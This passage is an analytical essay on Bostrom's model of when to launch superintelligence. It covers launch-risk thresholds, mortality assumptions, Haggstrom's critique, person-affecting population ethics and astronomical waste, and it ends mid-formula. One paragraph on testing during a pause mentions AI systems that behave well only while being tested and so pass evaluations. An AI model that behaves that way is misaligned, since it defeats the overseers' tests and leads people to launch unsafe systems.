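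The average of the seven values is 50 per cent. If the system already exists, the first test comes about two months into the pause, when the average has fallen to 40 per cent. A pass makes the safer values more likely and lowers the average to 24 per cent, while a failure raises it to 64 per cent. People can therefore learn a good deal from one test about whether the system is terrible, but they can't use it to distinguish a risk of 10 per cent from one of 20.

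With tests, the best plan is a rule for deciding whether to launch or keep working based on the results so far, so there is no longer one best date. Bostrom used a computer to find this rule by working backwards from the latest possible launch.

Suppose again that the system will exist in five years, with safety progress of 5 per cent a year until then. In Bostrom's results, testing would lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average launch risk from 20.2 to 17.3 per cent. If the system already exists and the third stage of the pause brings safety progress of 10 per cent a year, testing would shorten the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years. The average risk would rise from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent, but people would still be better off because they would reach a safe launch sooner.

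The overall benefit is small in every scenario, at most 3.6 per cent on Bostrom's measure of value. He says this is partly because he made the tests infrequent and insensitive, and adds that real tests might also show researchers what to work on next. But the model leaves out systems that behave well only while someone is testing them. Such a system could pass repeatedly, and people who followed the rule would launch too early. Bostrom also points out that tests are useless if the people in charge would launch whatever the result.

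### People who cannot wait

The average is 40 remaining years, but people differ widely. Changing m0 in the basic formula can give a rough answer for individuals. In the first example, the risk is 50 per cent today and progress is 5 per cent a year. Someone with 10 years left on average has a threshold of 66 per cent, so their best date is today. Someone with 60 years left has a threshold of 23 per cent and would do best to wait almost 15 years.

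People whose lives are going badly also have reason to prefer an early launch, because they have less to lose if it fails and more to gain if it works. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are healthy and comfortable do.

Many writers on public policy think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. If we give extra weight to the worst-off people, and an early launch serves them better, the best date for the whole population moves earlier.

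Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, and so less time to wait for superintelligence. Their populations are younger, but their life expectancy is lower by enough to outweigh this.

It is less obvious whether old people are worse off than young people, since they have fewer years ahead of them but have already had more. Bostrom rejects the idea that having lived longer weakens a person's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without a treatment that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it merely for being younger. It seems better to him to compare their whole lifespans, which are equal.

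In rich countries, comparing whole lifespans also favours an earlier launch. Most older people there will probably live shorter lives than today's children, who should benefit from many more decades of medical progress. In poor countries the answer is less clear, because so many people die as infants.

### The "full cup" view

The best date would be much later on another view Bostrom considers, which he calls the "full cup". On this view, dying before about 70 is bad, but living far beyond 70 adds little, just as there is no point in pouring more into a full cup.

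Suppose that a 20-year-old can expect to live 47 of the 50 years before her seventieth birthday. If years after 70 counted for nothing, superintelligent medicine could give her at most three more years that count. At the same quality of life, she should prefer a launch to no launch only if the risk were below 6 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for the average person in Bostrom's original calculation. People over 70 would have almost nothing to gain or lose, so the date would depend on the interests of the young, who can wait. A much better quality of life would still give her a reason to accept more risk.

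Bostrom thinks people find this view attractive because they associate old age with illness, loneliness and loss of independence. He sees no reason why old people's lives should stop being valuable at 70 if medicine restored them and their friends and relatives to full health. He also cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. When the researchers asked the survivors again a year later, they were willing to give up even less.

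The study is good evidence that people past 70 still value their lives, even in poor health. It is little evidence on whether a 900th year would be worth as much as an 80th, and most of the 1,400 years in Bostrom's calculation are far beyond any lifespan people have experienced. Someone could deny that a life is complete at 70 and still think it is complete at 200.

### Pauses that go wrong

These calculations treat the launch date as something one person could set. But as Bostrom says, nobody has that much control, and trying to reach the best date might lead to a worse one. This is one of his reasons for not drawing any policy conclusions from the models.

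Most of his practical warnings concern badly run pauses. If a pause comes too early and brings no visible benefit, people may refuse a later one that would do more good. Developers might move to less careful countries or continue in secret, and an exemption for national security could shift the work from civilian companies to the military. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving while nobody is allowed to train large models, so that AI advances suddenly and dangerously once the pause ends.

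Bostrom considers a pause by the leading developer less risky in these respects. A company that is ahead of its rivals can use some of its lead for safety work, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but with more danger of going on too long or becoming permanent. An international agreement could prevent some of the problems of a national moratorium, such as a race between militaries, if inspectors could verify it. Bostrom also sees a place for limited deals. For example, if American and Chinese projects were level just before a dangerous step, both sides could agree to stop large training runs for a fixed period.

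His list covers the ways a pause could fail in much more detail than the ways a hurried launch could. He does mention that campaigning for a pause might bring more money for safety work even if no pause followed.

### Haggstrom's criticism

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Haggstrom objects to the whole calculation. He counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI, and Bostrom's paper shocked him. Bostrom's earlier work had helped persuade people that future generations matter enormously, yet this calculation leaves them out.

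Bostrom says that he is working out what follows if only existing people count. Haggstrom calls this statement a "deniability clause". He expects readers to take the paper as a case for speed, while Bostrom can tell any critic that the conclusions are not his own. Haggstrom thinks an author is also responsible for what he chooses to study first, particularly if a disaster might come before he gets to the rest.

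This is a fair complaint about emphasis. The paper's abstract and conclusion compare superintelligence to surgery in general terms, and a reader could easily forget that the comparison depends on who counts. But the complaint is not an objection to the mathematics, and many people care mainly about those now alive. Working out what their view implies is useful even to someone who rejects it.

Haggstrom also points out that the paper sometimes favours an immediate launch at a risk as high as 95 per cent. That is true in the basic model, but only if safety research makes no progress. If it removed even 0.1 per cent of the risk each year, the best wait would be 17 years.

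Haggstrom's deeper criticism is that the calculation counts people's welfare and mostly ignores their preferences. Bostrom does consider that people care about one another. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and the young may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. But this covers only concern for people already alive. Haggstrom also cares about future generations, and the formula leaves out that preference even though he is one of the living.

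Haggstrom believes that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of an AI catastrophe they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would find the question absurd and would not accept even 1 per cent. He offers no survey to support this. If he is right, launching at a 32 per cent risk would go against the wishes of most of the people it is supposed to benefit. When there is a high chance that everyone dies, he also rejects the paternalistic argument that people misjudge their own interests.

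He would require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent. But a vote would not settle the conflict between age groups, because the young outnumber the old, and a date that suited the young could come too late for most people with ten years left to live.

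## How the result depends on mortality, medicine and repeated decisions

Bostrom's basic model overestimates deaths in the early years of a delay. At its constant yearly death risk of 1 in 40, about 205 million of today's 8.3 billion people would die in the first year, compared with about 64 million a year in reality. The model underestimates later deaths, so the average remaining life is still 40 years. The timing of deaths affects the best launch date, though not the choice between launching now and never.

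### Deaths that come later

A more realistic curve starts at today's death rate of 0.77 per cent a year and rises as the people being counted grow older, since babies born during the delay are not added to the group. If each year's rate is 1.037 times the previous year's, the average remaining life is again 40 years. This smooth curve only roughly approximates actual life tables, which differ between countries.

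| Years from now | Still alive, constant risk of 1 in 40 | Still alive, rising risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 91% |
| 20 | 61% | 80% |
| 40 | 37% | 50% |
| 60 | 22% | 19% |
| 80 | 14% | 3% |

The formula for the risk threshold needs only one change. If m(t) is the death rate t years from now, it becomes

P*(t) = (m(t) − m1)/(m(t) + r).

The threshold now rises over time while the launch risk falls, and the best date is when the two meet. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and safety progress of 5 per cent a year, the threshold today is 12 per cent, compared with 32 per cent in the basic model. The two meet after 17 years, at a launch risk of 21 per cent.

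The next table repeats the calculation for other rates of safety progress. The middle column uses Bostrom's formula, and the last column is a rough calculation using the rising death rate.

| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Best wait and launch risk, constant death rate | Best wait and launch risk, rising death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None, 50% | 7 years, 46% |
| 5% | 8.8 years, 32% | 17 years, 21% |
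| 10% | 9.4 years, 19% | 15 years, 11% |
| 50% | 3.9 years, 3.4% | 5.3 years, 1.2% |

The wait in the main example roughly doubles because research has time to make the launch safer in the early years, when few people die. If the average remaining life is 45 years, which is quite possible because Bostrom's estimate is rough, the wait would be between 18 and 19 years.

With a rising death rate, an immediate launch is no longer always best, even without safety progress. At a launch risk of 95 per cent, launching at once is best in the basic model, but with the rising death rate people would do better to live through 17 fairly safe years before launching.

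Bostrom's refinements don't remove the difference. With a 3 per cent discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, the wait in the example grows from 5.7 years to about 11. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on his numbers, and his general pattern holds. The wait is still longest when safety progress is fairly slow, and it still ends while many of today's people are alive. But his conclusion that the best delay is usually less than ten years depends heavily on the constant death rate.

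### Slowing ageing without superintelligence

If ageing were cured without superintelligence, there might be no reason to launch. In the basic formula, the threshold is zero if the death rate is already as low as m1, so people should never launch. The only gain left would be a better quality of life, which the basic formula leaves out.

The cure could affect the timing before it exists. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90 per cent within five years. They might then prefer to launch in 50 years, when the risk could be minimal. If the death rate also fell by 90 per cent after five years, the 50-year wait would be as deadly as 9.5 years at today's rate (5 + 45 × 0.1). In his basic model, 79 per cent of people would live to see the launch, compared with 29 per cent without the cure.

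He also tests a sudden change in mortality when a superintelligent system first exists. The table gives the best pauses he finds, starting from that moment. It assumes that the system arrives in five years and that research removes 5 per cent of the risk each year until then. It also includes discounting at 3 per cent, a better life after the launch and diminishing value of extra years of life.

| Launch risk today | Death rate stays at 1 in 40 | Death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 | Death rate doubles to 1 in 20 |
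|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 2.2 years | 7.4 years | 1.3 years |
| 95% | 5.0 years | 13.6 years | 1.3 years |

The pauses in the middle column are surprisingly short given the very low death rate. Bostrom explains that most of the safety gains come early in the pause, and that the discount rate of 3 per cent a year outweighs such a low death rate. When he halves the discount rate, the pause for a starting risk of 80 per cent grows from 7.4 to 22.2 years.

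He thinks that if mortality changed dramatically around that time, it would more likely rise, because AI just short of superintelligence might help people make biological weapons or set off a major war. But the last column describes a very violent world, since raising the annual risk of death from 1 in 40 to 1 in 20 would mean roughly 200 million extra deaths in the first year.

One commenter on Bostrom's paper complained that he modelled safety progress in great detail but never estimated the chance of a medical breakthrough without superintelligence. This is a fair objection, and a simple extension of the basic formula shows how much the chance matters. Suppose that a cure for ageing arrives at a yearly rate c, gives everyone the full 1,400 years, and removes any reason to launch. The threshold becomes

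P* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r + c).

The chance of a cure has the same effect as extra safety progress, because a person who gets the cure no longer has to run the launch risk. A 2 per cent chance each year, or one in three within 20 years, lengthens the wait in the main example from 8.8 to 13.3 years. If safety progress is only 1 per cent a year, the same chance changes the best plan from launching today to waiting 12 years. With the rising death rate, it adds less, lengthening the wait in the main example from 17 years to about 20.

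In reply to another reader, Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would lengthen the best timeline for existing people. But he said that technical progress had been slow and that expensive treatments would have trouble reaching enough of the world. He hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research, though he gave no probability, and he saw this as another reason to pause late rather than early. An AI able to cure ageing might be nearly as dangerous as the superintelligence people were trying to postpone, in which case c should be low for any cure that comes without much added risk.

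Readers also raised cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. If it works, some of the deaths during a delay are not final. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that the technology has been good enough for decades, but so few people use it that at present it would hardly change the average.

### How quickly cures would reach people

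If the new medicine takes ten years to reach people instead of arriving on launch day, the best wait before launch hardly changes with a constant death rate, going from 8.8 to 9.0 years. This is because launching a year earlier still brings the medicine a year sooner.

With the rising death rate, a ten-year lag in distributing the medicine shortens the best wait from 17 years to about 14. The lag makes superintelligence less valuable to the living, but it also gives them a reason to start earlier, because they will be older when the medicine reaches them and more of them will die in each further year of waiting.

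A commenter on Bostrom's paper suggested that access might be so unequal that only about 3,000 billionaires would get the longer lives. This would raise the world's average remaining life by about four hours, so if the alternative were never to launch, the highest launch risk worth taking would be about 1 in 81,000.

Only very narrow access has such a drastic effect on the average. If one person in ten got the full 1,400 years and everyone else kept their 40, the average would be 176 years. People could then accept a risk of up to 77 per cent rather than never launch, and the best wait in the basic example would be 13.3 years. But nine people in ten would gain no extra years, so they should refuse any launch risk unless superintelligence improved their lives in some other way.

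### Always three more years

Another commenter argued that if a model counts only the living, its launch date might never arrive. Suppose the best date under the model is three years away. A year later, the people then alive still have 40 years left on average, so the best date is again three years away, and so on every year after that.

The basic formula does not keep postponing the launch, because its threshold stays fixed while the launch risk falls. In the main example, people first plan to wait 8.8 years, until the risk reaches 32 per cent. After three years the risk is 43 per cent and the formula gives a wait of 5.8 years, so the launch date is unchanged. The commenter was right that average life expectancy could be the same each year, but overlooked the drop in risk.

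The objection is stronger under more realistic assumptions about mortality. People alive today would do best with a launch in 17 years, when the survivors will be older and dying at a rate of about 1.4 per cent a year. A government deciding then would probably count everyone alive at the time, including those born in the meantime. If the population had the same mix of ages as today's, its death rate would again be 0.77 per cent and its threshold would be 12 per cent. The government would therefore postpone the launch until 28 years from now, which is 11 years later than people alive today would have wanted.

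A launch could be postponed for ever if safety progress stalled without anyone realising. Suppose the risk is stuck at 40 per cent, but researchers always expect to start lowering it again by 5 per cent a year. If they followed the basic formula, they would decide each year to wait another 4.5 years. If they knew that progress had stopped for good, they would launch at once, because by the same formula launching is better than never launching at any risk below 97 per cent.

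People who discount the future might also deliberately choose never to launch. With a 3 per cent discount rate and no safety progress, the threshold in the basic model is a risk of 44 per cent. At a risk of 50 per cent, they should therefore never launch, as Bostrom's table shows. This choice is consistent, unlike endless procrastination, because they never planned to launch.

Bostrom describes another way a launch might never happen. The people in charge may always belong to a group that prefers to wait, such as people who are neither very old nor very sick. By the time one set of leaders would be ready to launch, others with their own reasons for delay may have replaced them.

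A council whose members are always 50 illustrates the problem. Suppose a person's yearly chance of dying is a constant 0.07 per cent plus an age-related part that is 0.25 per cent at 50 and doubles about every seven years. This is close to mortality in rich countries. Research has stalled at a launch risk of 10 per cent, and the members discount later years at 3 per cent. If they considered only themselves, they would plan to launch in about three years, when they are old enough for the gamble to be worthwhile. But if new 50-year-olds always replace them before then, each new council will make the same plan and the launch will never happen.

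This endless delay is what the commenter feared, but it happens only if several things go wrong at once. A council of 65-year-olds would launch immediately. If research kept progressing, even the younger council would eventually launch. Bostrom also expects competition between developers to prevent most endless delays.

### An 80-year-old and a 20-year-old

The figures below show the best launch date for individuals of different ages, based on the same mortality curve. They are again a rough calculation, with a launch risk of 50 per cent today, safety progress of 5 per cent a year and no discounting.

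| Age today | Best wait | Launch risk at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36 years | 8% |
| 50 | 17 years | 21% |
| 65 | 8 years | 33% |
| 80 | About 2 months | 49% |

A healthy 20-year-old's death rate is already about as low as the new medicine is supposed to make it. An earlier launch would hardly lower her chance of dying this year, so she can wait until her fifties while researchers work on safety. An 80-year-old has a 5 per cent chance of dying within the year and about nine years left on average, so he can't wait long for a safer launch.

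Any single launch date for superintelligence would be bad for somebody. A launch today would give a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old another 700 years each on average. A launch in 17 years would raise the 20-year-old's average to about 1,100 years but cut the 80-year-old's to about 125, because the 80-year-old would have only a one-in-ten chance of living to see it.

The gap is smaller if people are impatient and expect a better life after the launch. With a 3 per cent discount rate and life twice as good, the 20-year-old's best wait falls from 36 years to 18, because she now gains from a launch while she is still young.

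The 80-year-old's figures also assume that medicine can make him young again. If it could only stop his ageing, he would keep his 5 per cent yearly risk and have about 20 years left instead of nine. If the alternative were never to launch, the highest launch risk worth taking would then be about 53 per cent for him, compared with more than 99 per cent if he could be rejuvenated. The 20-year-old would need only the simpler treatment, since stopping her ageing at 20 would give her the full 1,400 years.

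## Which person-affecting views count only the living

Bostrom's calculation includes a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old, but not a child who will be born next year. Some person-affecting views also give weight to people who are not yet alive, so counting only the living requires a further argument.

### The argument for leaving out future people

The argument has five steps:

1. One outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone.
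2. Existing is not better for a person than never existing.
3. So if humanity dies out, the absence of later generations is not in itself a loss, because it is not worse for anyone.
4. Whether anyone beyond the people alive today will exist depends on what we choose.
5. So only the gains and losses of people alive today count.

*A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* (Thornley, 2024) traces many person-affecting views to the first two claims. The usual argument for the second claim is that if existing were better for a person than never existing, then never existing would have to be worse for them, and it is hard to see how anything could be worse for someone who never exists.

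The first claim alone does not exclude anybody. Someone who accepts it but thinks that existing can be good for a person could count every future generation in full. The two claims together imply that creating a person who will live in agony is no worse than creating nobody, because if existing cannot be better than never existing, then by the same reasoning it cannot be worse. To avoid this result, many defenders of person-affecting views treat bad lives differently from good ones.

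Step 4 is where the main versions of the view divide, because they disagree about which people a choice must take as given.

### Children born during a 20-year delay

Suppose a launch today would carry a 20 per cent risk, and 20 years of research would lower it to 7 per cent. About 130 million children are born each year, so 2.6 billion would be born during the delay. The table uses the rising death rate from the earlier calculations, under which a fifth of the people alive today would die before the later launch.

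| | Launch today | Launch in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Launch risk | 20% | 7% |
| Average remaining years for people alive today | 1,120 | 1,060 |
| Children born in the next 20 years, on average | 2.1 billion | 2.6 billion |
| Average length of those children's lives | 1,400 years | 1,310 years |

Each living person would lose about 60 years by waiting. Counting the children in full would almost exactly cancel that loss, even if later generations were left out.

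According to *presentism*, only people who exist at the time of the decision count. A presentist would launch today rather than wait 20 years. Presentism is the only person-affecting view that always matches the existing-people count, and its verdicts change as new people are born. If the launch did not happen today, presentists in 20 years would count all 2.6 billion children born in the meantime.

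*Necessitarianism* counts only the people who will exist whatever we choose. If a launch today killed everyone, no more children would be born, and if it succeeded, the children born would be different from those born if we waited. So no future child (apart from some already conceived) is certain to exist, and a necessitarian would also launch today.

Presentism and necessitarianism can favor different launch dates if nobody can build the system for another 20 years. A government might then decide today whether to launch it in year 20 or year 25. If it kept the decision secret and changed nothing else, the same children would be born in the first 20 years either way. A necessitarian would count them, which would favor a later launch because they are young and can wait longer. A presentist would not count them. But if the government announced its choice, people would change their plans and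 have different children, who would no longer count for the necessitarian. It seems odd that whether a child counts should depend on whether the government announces its decision.

*Comparativism* counts the welfare of a good life in a comparison between two outcomes only if the person exists in both. Suppose the possible launch dates are today, year 20 and year 25. A girl born in year 10 would not exist if a launch today were fatal, so a necessitarian would ignore her even when choosing between the two later dates, which is odd. A comparativist would count her in that choice because she exists either way.

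On *actualism*, everyone who actually exists at some time counts. If we wait, the 2.6 billion children will exist, with about 3.4 trillion years of life between them. Their interests make waiting look right, since they would not have existed if we had launched today. But if we launch today and succeed, a different 2.6 billion children will exist, and their interests make launching look right. A strong form of actualism is therefore little help to anyone who has yet to choose, since, as Thornley notes, a choice can become required because we make it.

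### When bad lives count and good lives do not

Philosophers call the exception for bad lives the *asymmetry*. On asymmetric views, we have a reason not to create people who would be miserable, but no reason to create people because they would be happy.

Suppose 1 in 100 of the children born during the delay would have a life that was bad overall. The 26 million bad lives would count against waiting, but the 2.57 billion good ones would not count in its favour. A launch today has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, which would prevent all of those births. If good lives could never make up for bad ones, the chance of preventing these births would count in favour of launching.

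Thornley sorts person-affecting views by what creating good lives can justify. On "very hard" views, it can justify neither creating bad lives nor harming people who already count. On "hard" views, creating enough good lives can justify creating some bad ones, but not harming people who already count. On "soft" views, it can justify both.

How to apply these views to risky choices is not settled. But if we treat the 60 years that the average living person would lose as a harm, hard and very hard views forbid waiting 20 years for the sake of future people. Soft views permit waiting if the future would be good enough, but never require it. Someone with a soft view could therefore regard both dates as acceptable, a result that Bostrom's formula cannot produce.

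The pattern holds however small the sacrifice is. Thornley describes a case, suggested by a referee, in which the present generation will have wonderful lives whatever happens, but later generations will exist only if one person scratches a finger. Hard views require that person not to scratch it, and soft views permit them not to. For many people, that is reason enough to doubt that the happiness of future generations counts for nothing.

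### Who is born depends on the launch date

A person grows from one particular egg and sperm, so if her parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Changing the launch date would alter people's jobs, travel and plans, and therefore when they conceive children. After a few generations, hardly anyone would exist under both launch dates.

This creates what Derek Parfit called the *non-identity problem*. Suppose a hurried launch left people in the 22nd century with lives barely worth living, while a careful one would have led to wonderful lives for the same number of different people. The people in the worse world have no complaint on their own behalf, because with a careful launch they would never have existed. The first two claims in the argument therefore imply that the careful launch is no better for anyone born after it. Most people would still say the hurried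 launch was a mistake.

*Impure non identity problem* (Tomlin 2022) distinguishes harms from "impersonal losses". A harm makes someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. An impersonal loss occurs when someone comes to exist with lower wellbeing than a different person who would otherwise have existed. Delaying superintelligence harms people who die waiting for the new medicine, while rushing it might cause an impersonal loss by giving later generations worse lives than the people who would otherwise have existed.

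Defenders of person-affecting views have responded in two ways. On narrow views, we compare a person's life in one future only with that same person's life in the other, so the hurried launch does no wrong to later generations. On wide views, we pair the people in one future with different people in the other and compare their lives as if they were the same people, which makes the hurried launch much worse. But wide views do not make extinction worse, because an empty future has nobody to pair with the people who would have lived.

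Thornley also argues in a separate paper that both responses fail. Suppose a couple can have Amy, with a welfare of 1, or Bobby, with a welfare of 100. On a narrow view, they may choose either. If they can also have both children, each with a welfare of 10, then having Amy alone seems wrong, because she could have had 10 and Bobby could have had a good life too. Having both also seems wrong, because Bobby could have had 100. The only permissible choice left is to have Bobby alone, so adding an option the couple should not take has made it wrong to have Amy alone.

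On a wide view, the parents should have Bobby rather than Amy. But suppose they have already had Amy and can have Bobby years later. If they must now have him, their duty depends on a choice they made long ago. If they don't have to, they can end up with only Amy by making two separate decisions, even though it would have been wrong to choose that outcome in a single decision.

Both kinds of view have a reasonable answer. The third option gives Amy a complaint she did not have before, which explains why choosing her alone becomes wrong. Once Amy exists, the couple can no longer have Bobby instead of her, so it is not surprising that their duties have changed.

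### Thornley's fission argument

Thornley's more general argument starts from one of Parfit's cases. Surgeons can divide Anna's brain and put each half into an exact copy of her body. The two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, would both have her memories and character, and her stream of consciousness would continue into each of them.

Without the operation, Anna's life will have a welfare of 80. With it, she will have 70 before she splits into Lefty and Righty, who will each have 100 afterwards. A person-affecting theorist has to decide whether Lefty and Righty are new people, because on that view the happiness of new people is no reason to create them.

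If Lefty and Righty both count as new people, the operation looks bad, because Anna's own total falls from 80 to 70. But it seems good for Anna. If only Lefty survived, she would have everything that matters in survival, and it is hard to see how Righty's survival could make her worse off. Treating only one of them as new would be arbitrary, since they are exactly alike.

Another possibility is to give each of them half weight. Thornley tests this with three outcomes:

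| | Anna before any split | Lefty | Righty | Total with half weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No operation | 80 | – | – | 80 |
| First operation | 10 | 90 | 10 | 60 |
| Second operation | 10 | 60 | 60 | 70 |

The first operation seems better for Anna than none, because she and Lefty alone would have 100, and Righty's life is also good. The second seems better for her than the first, because it is more equal and has a higher total. The second operation should therefore be better than none, but it ranks lower under half weight.

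The remaining option is to count Lefty and Righty in full. Thornley argues that person-affecting views then have the same troubling results as impersonal ones. He imagines an Earth that supports 10 billion people a century for a billion years, or 10^17 lives. On total utilitarianism, the 8 billion people alive now should make their lives barely worth living in exchange for a tiny increase in the chance of that future. Thornley gives the increase as 0.0000008, but 8 billion divided by 10^17 is 0.00000008, or 1 in 12.5 million.

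Person-affecting views normally avoid this demand. But suppose people reproduced like amoebae, splitting every 70 years, so that everyone in the distant future was continuous with someone alive today. If people who result from a split count in full, a person-affecting view that adds up welfare and goes by averages would demand the same sacrifice.

One reply is that the problem comes from adding up welfare or betting on tiny probabilities, not from who counts. Thornley answers that dropping those rules would help impersonal views just as much. A better reply is that the amoeba-like people would be making the sacrifice for their own survival, which person-affecting views treat as special. Thornley admits that he has no further argument here and says only that the thought gives him little comfort. Anyone who does find it important still has a case for treating new people differently.

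People might also become able to split, if they could copy their minds onto computers. If a living person survived in each of her copies, and every copy counted in full, a view that counts only existing people could cover a vast future population. Extinction might then be nearly as bad on that view as on the impersonal one.

### Pummer's reasons against extinction

Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, accepts that there is moral pressure to avoid extinction and denies only that the happiness of possible people is a source of it. His view concerns which acts are right or wrong, and he takes no position on whether a world with more happy people is better.

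Pummer distinguishes reasons that can make an act a duty from reasons that can only make it permissible. If you can save a stranger's life by pressing a button, you have a duty to do it. If saving him would mean losing your legs, that loss makes it permissible to refuse, though you may still choose to save him. Pummer applies the same distinction to creating new lives. The suffering in a possible life can make it a duty not to create that life, while the happiness can only make creating it permissible. So creating Amy, who would have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering, is permissible but not a duty.

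This also gives Pummer an answer to many non-identity cases. If you could instead create Bobby, with 60 years of happiness and no suffering, it would be wrong to create Amy, because her suffering counts against creating her and she would have no extra happiness to justify it. By the same reasoning, it would be wrong to hurry a launch if that led to more suffering in later generations and no more happiness. The answer is weaker if neither future would contain suffering but the hurried one would contain less happiness. Pummer accepts that we may create the less happy people in such a case, and thinks we find this hard to believe partly because we can't properly imagine lives without suffering.

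A view like this might favour extinction unless future people's happiness can offset their suffering, since every future generation will suffer to some extent. Pummer considers a small version of the problem, in which pressing a button would save Fred from a broken toe and, as a side effect, create Amy, who would have 60 good years and six bad months. Pummer thinks you must press it, so he adds a principle by which Amy's happiness can cancel her suffering as a reason against creating her. That principle allows the duty to save living people from a fatal launch to stand, even though later generations would suffer as a result and their suffering might otherwise outweigh the duty.

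On Pummer's view, people who would die during a delay in launching superintelligence can object to it. The happiness of possible people cannot create a duty to wait, but it could make waiting permissible. Pummer thinks that an act that would very probably lead to 10^20 happy lives would plausibly be permissible even if it meant failing to save 100 existing people. He leaves open what to say about a one-in-a-billion chance of the same benefit. The chance that a delay would benefit the distant future might fall anywhere between these two, and far more than 100 people would die during the delay.

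### Living people who care about posterity

Haggstrom and a commenter on the paper both objected that Bostrom's formula leaves out living people's wish for humanity to continue. If such a wish is part of people's welfare, extinction also harms the living by thwarting this wish, and a count of existing people's welfare should include that harm.

Bostrom agreed that people have these preferences, but he said the wish for the world not to end belonged in an analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had set aside for possible later work. This doesn't quite meet the objection, because people alive now have that wish. In the paper, he considers counting people's concern for their grandchildren as part of their own interests, so he needs a reason to treat their concern for humanity differently.

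A person's wish for humanity to continue may have no effect on how well their life goes. If welfare consists only of experiences, a launch that killed everyone instantly would frustrate that wish without anyone feeling it, though fear of extinction could still make people's lives worse beforehand. If welfare consists of getting what one wants, the end of humanity would harm everyone who wanted it to continue, including people who died long before.

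That second theory seems too broad. Parfit gave the example of a man who meets a sick stranger, hopes she will recover, and forgets about her. Years later she recovers, and he never hears of it. It is hard to believe that her recovery makes his life better. A common response is to count only wishes that concern a person's own life and projects. A scientist who has spent 40 years on work for later generations then has a strong claim that extinction would spoil part of her life, while someone who merely hopes that humanity will continue has a weaker one.

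Bostrom's basic model can show how much these wishes would matter. Suppose that humanity's survival is worth B extra years of life to each person alive today, whether or not they live to see it, and that humanity would also survive without a launch. A launch then beats never launching if the risk is below 1,360/(1,400 + B). When people can choose the date, the risk threshold after t years becomes

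P* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r·(1 + B·m1·e^(m0·t))).

The table applies both formulas, using a starting risk of 50 per cent and safety progress of 5 per cent a year to calculate the best wait.

| Value of humanity's survival to each living person | Highest launch risk worth taking, if the alternative is never | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 8.8 years |
| 40 years of life | 94% | 9.3 years |
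| 140 years of life | 88% | 10.4 years |
| 1,400 years of life | 49% | 24.5 years |

Even people who cared as much about posterity as about the rest of an ordinary life would wait only six months longer to launch superintelligence. Concern for posterity has a large effect on the timing only if they value posterity as much as a substantial part of the 1,400 years of life that a successful launch is assumed to give them.

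The longer waits also depend on counting the wishes of people who die before the launch. If humanity's survival benefited only those who lived to see the launch succeed, it would be another reward for reaching that day. Even valued at 1,400 years, it would then shorten the best wait slightly, from 8.8 years to 8.5.

Many people who want humanity to continue would also reject this way of counting their wish. They think extinction would be bad because the lives of future people matter, not because it would disappoint them. If they are right, those lives should count directly, regardless of how many living people care about them.

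## The best launch date when future generations count

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom counts future lives directly and first argues for speed. Stars are burning fuel that a more advanced civilisation could use to support people, so each year of delay in spreading beyond Earth reduces the number of people who could ever live.

Bostrom estimates the loss from delay for the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes ours and has, by his count, about 10^13 stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, 10^23 people could live there at once. If each life lasted about a century, each second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion lives. The loss is far larger if computers can run human minds. Bostrom assumes that a computer built around one star could perform 10^42 operations a second and that a brain needs 10^17. The supercluster could then hold 10^38 people, and each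 second of delay would prevent about 10^29 lives.

Even on the lower estimate, a delay of a thousandth of a second would cost more lives than there are people alive today.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favor the fastest possible progress, because the lives lost to a delay are a tiny share of all the lives humanity could have. He writes that lowering existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He does not show the arithmetic, but he mentions that galaxies last for billions of years, and one percent of a billion years is 10 million years.

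Suppose humanity's future in space would last a billion years, with every year equally valuable. A delay of 10 million years would lose a hundredth of that future, which is as much as adding one percentage point to the chance of survival would gain. The acceptable delay is longer if survival is in doubt, because a delay loses nothing if humanity dies out anyway. If the chance of survival is 50 per cent, one more percentage point would make up for a delay of nearly 20 million years.

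By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about one in a billion. For someone who counts only the living, it must lower the risk by 0.77 percentage points, nearly 8 million times as much.

(Later writers often use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction. Bostrom meant the loss from delay, which he thought was the less important of the two.)

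Bostrom adds that his conclusion would still hold if later welfare were discounted somewhat. It would fail, however, at a constant yearly rate of the kind economists use. At 1 per cent a year, a billion-year future is worth only about a hundred undiscounted years, so raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would justify a delay of only one or two years. His argument works only if the discount rate is zero or soon falls close to it.

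### The date with the best chance of survival

If delay itself costs almost nothing, the best launch date is the one that gives humanity the best chance of reaching its long future. An early launch may kill everyone. But humanity may also be wiped out while it waits, for instance by an engineered pandemic. Let μ be the yearly chance of that, and suppose that a successful launch would end the danger. If the launch comes after t years, the chance that humanity survives both dangers is

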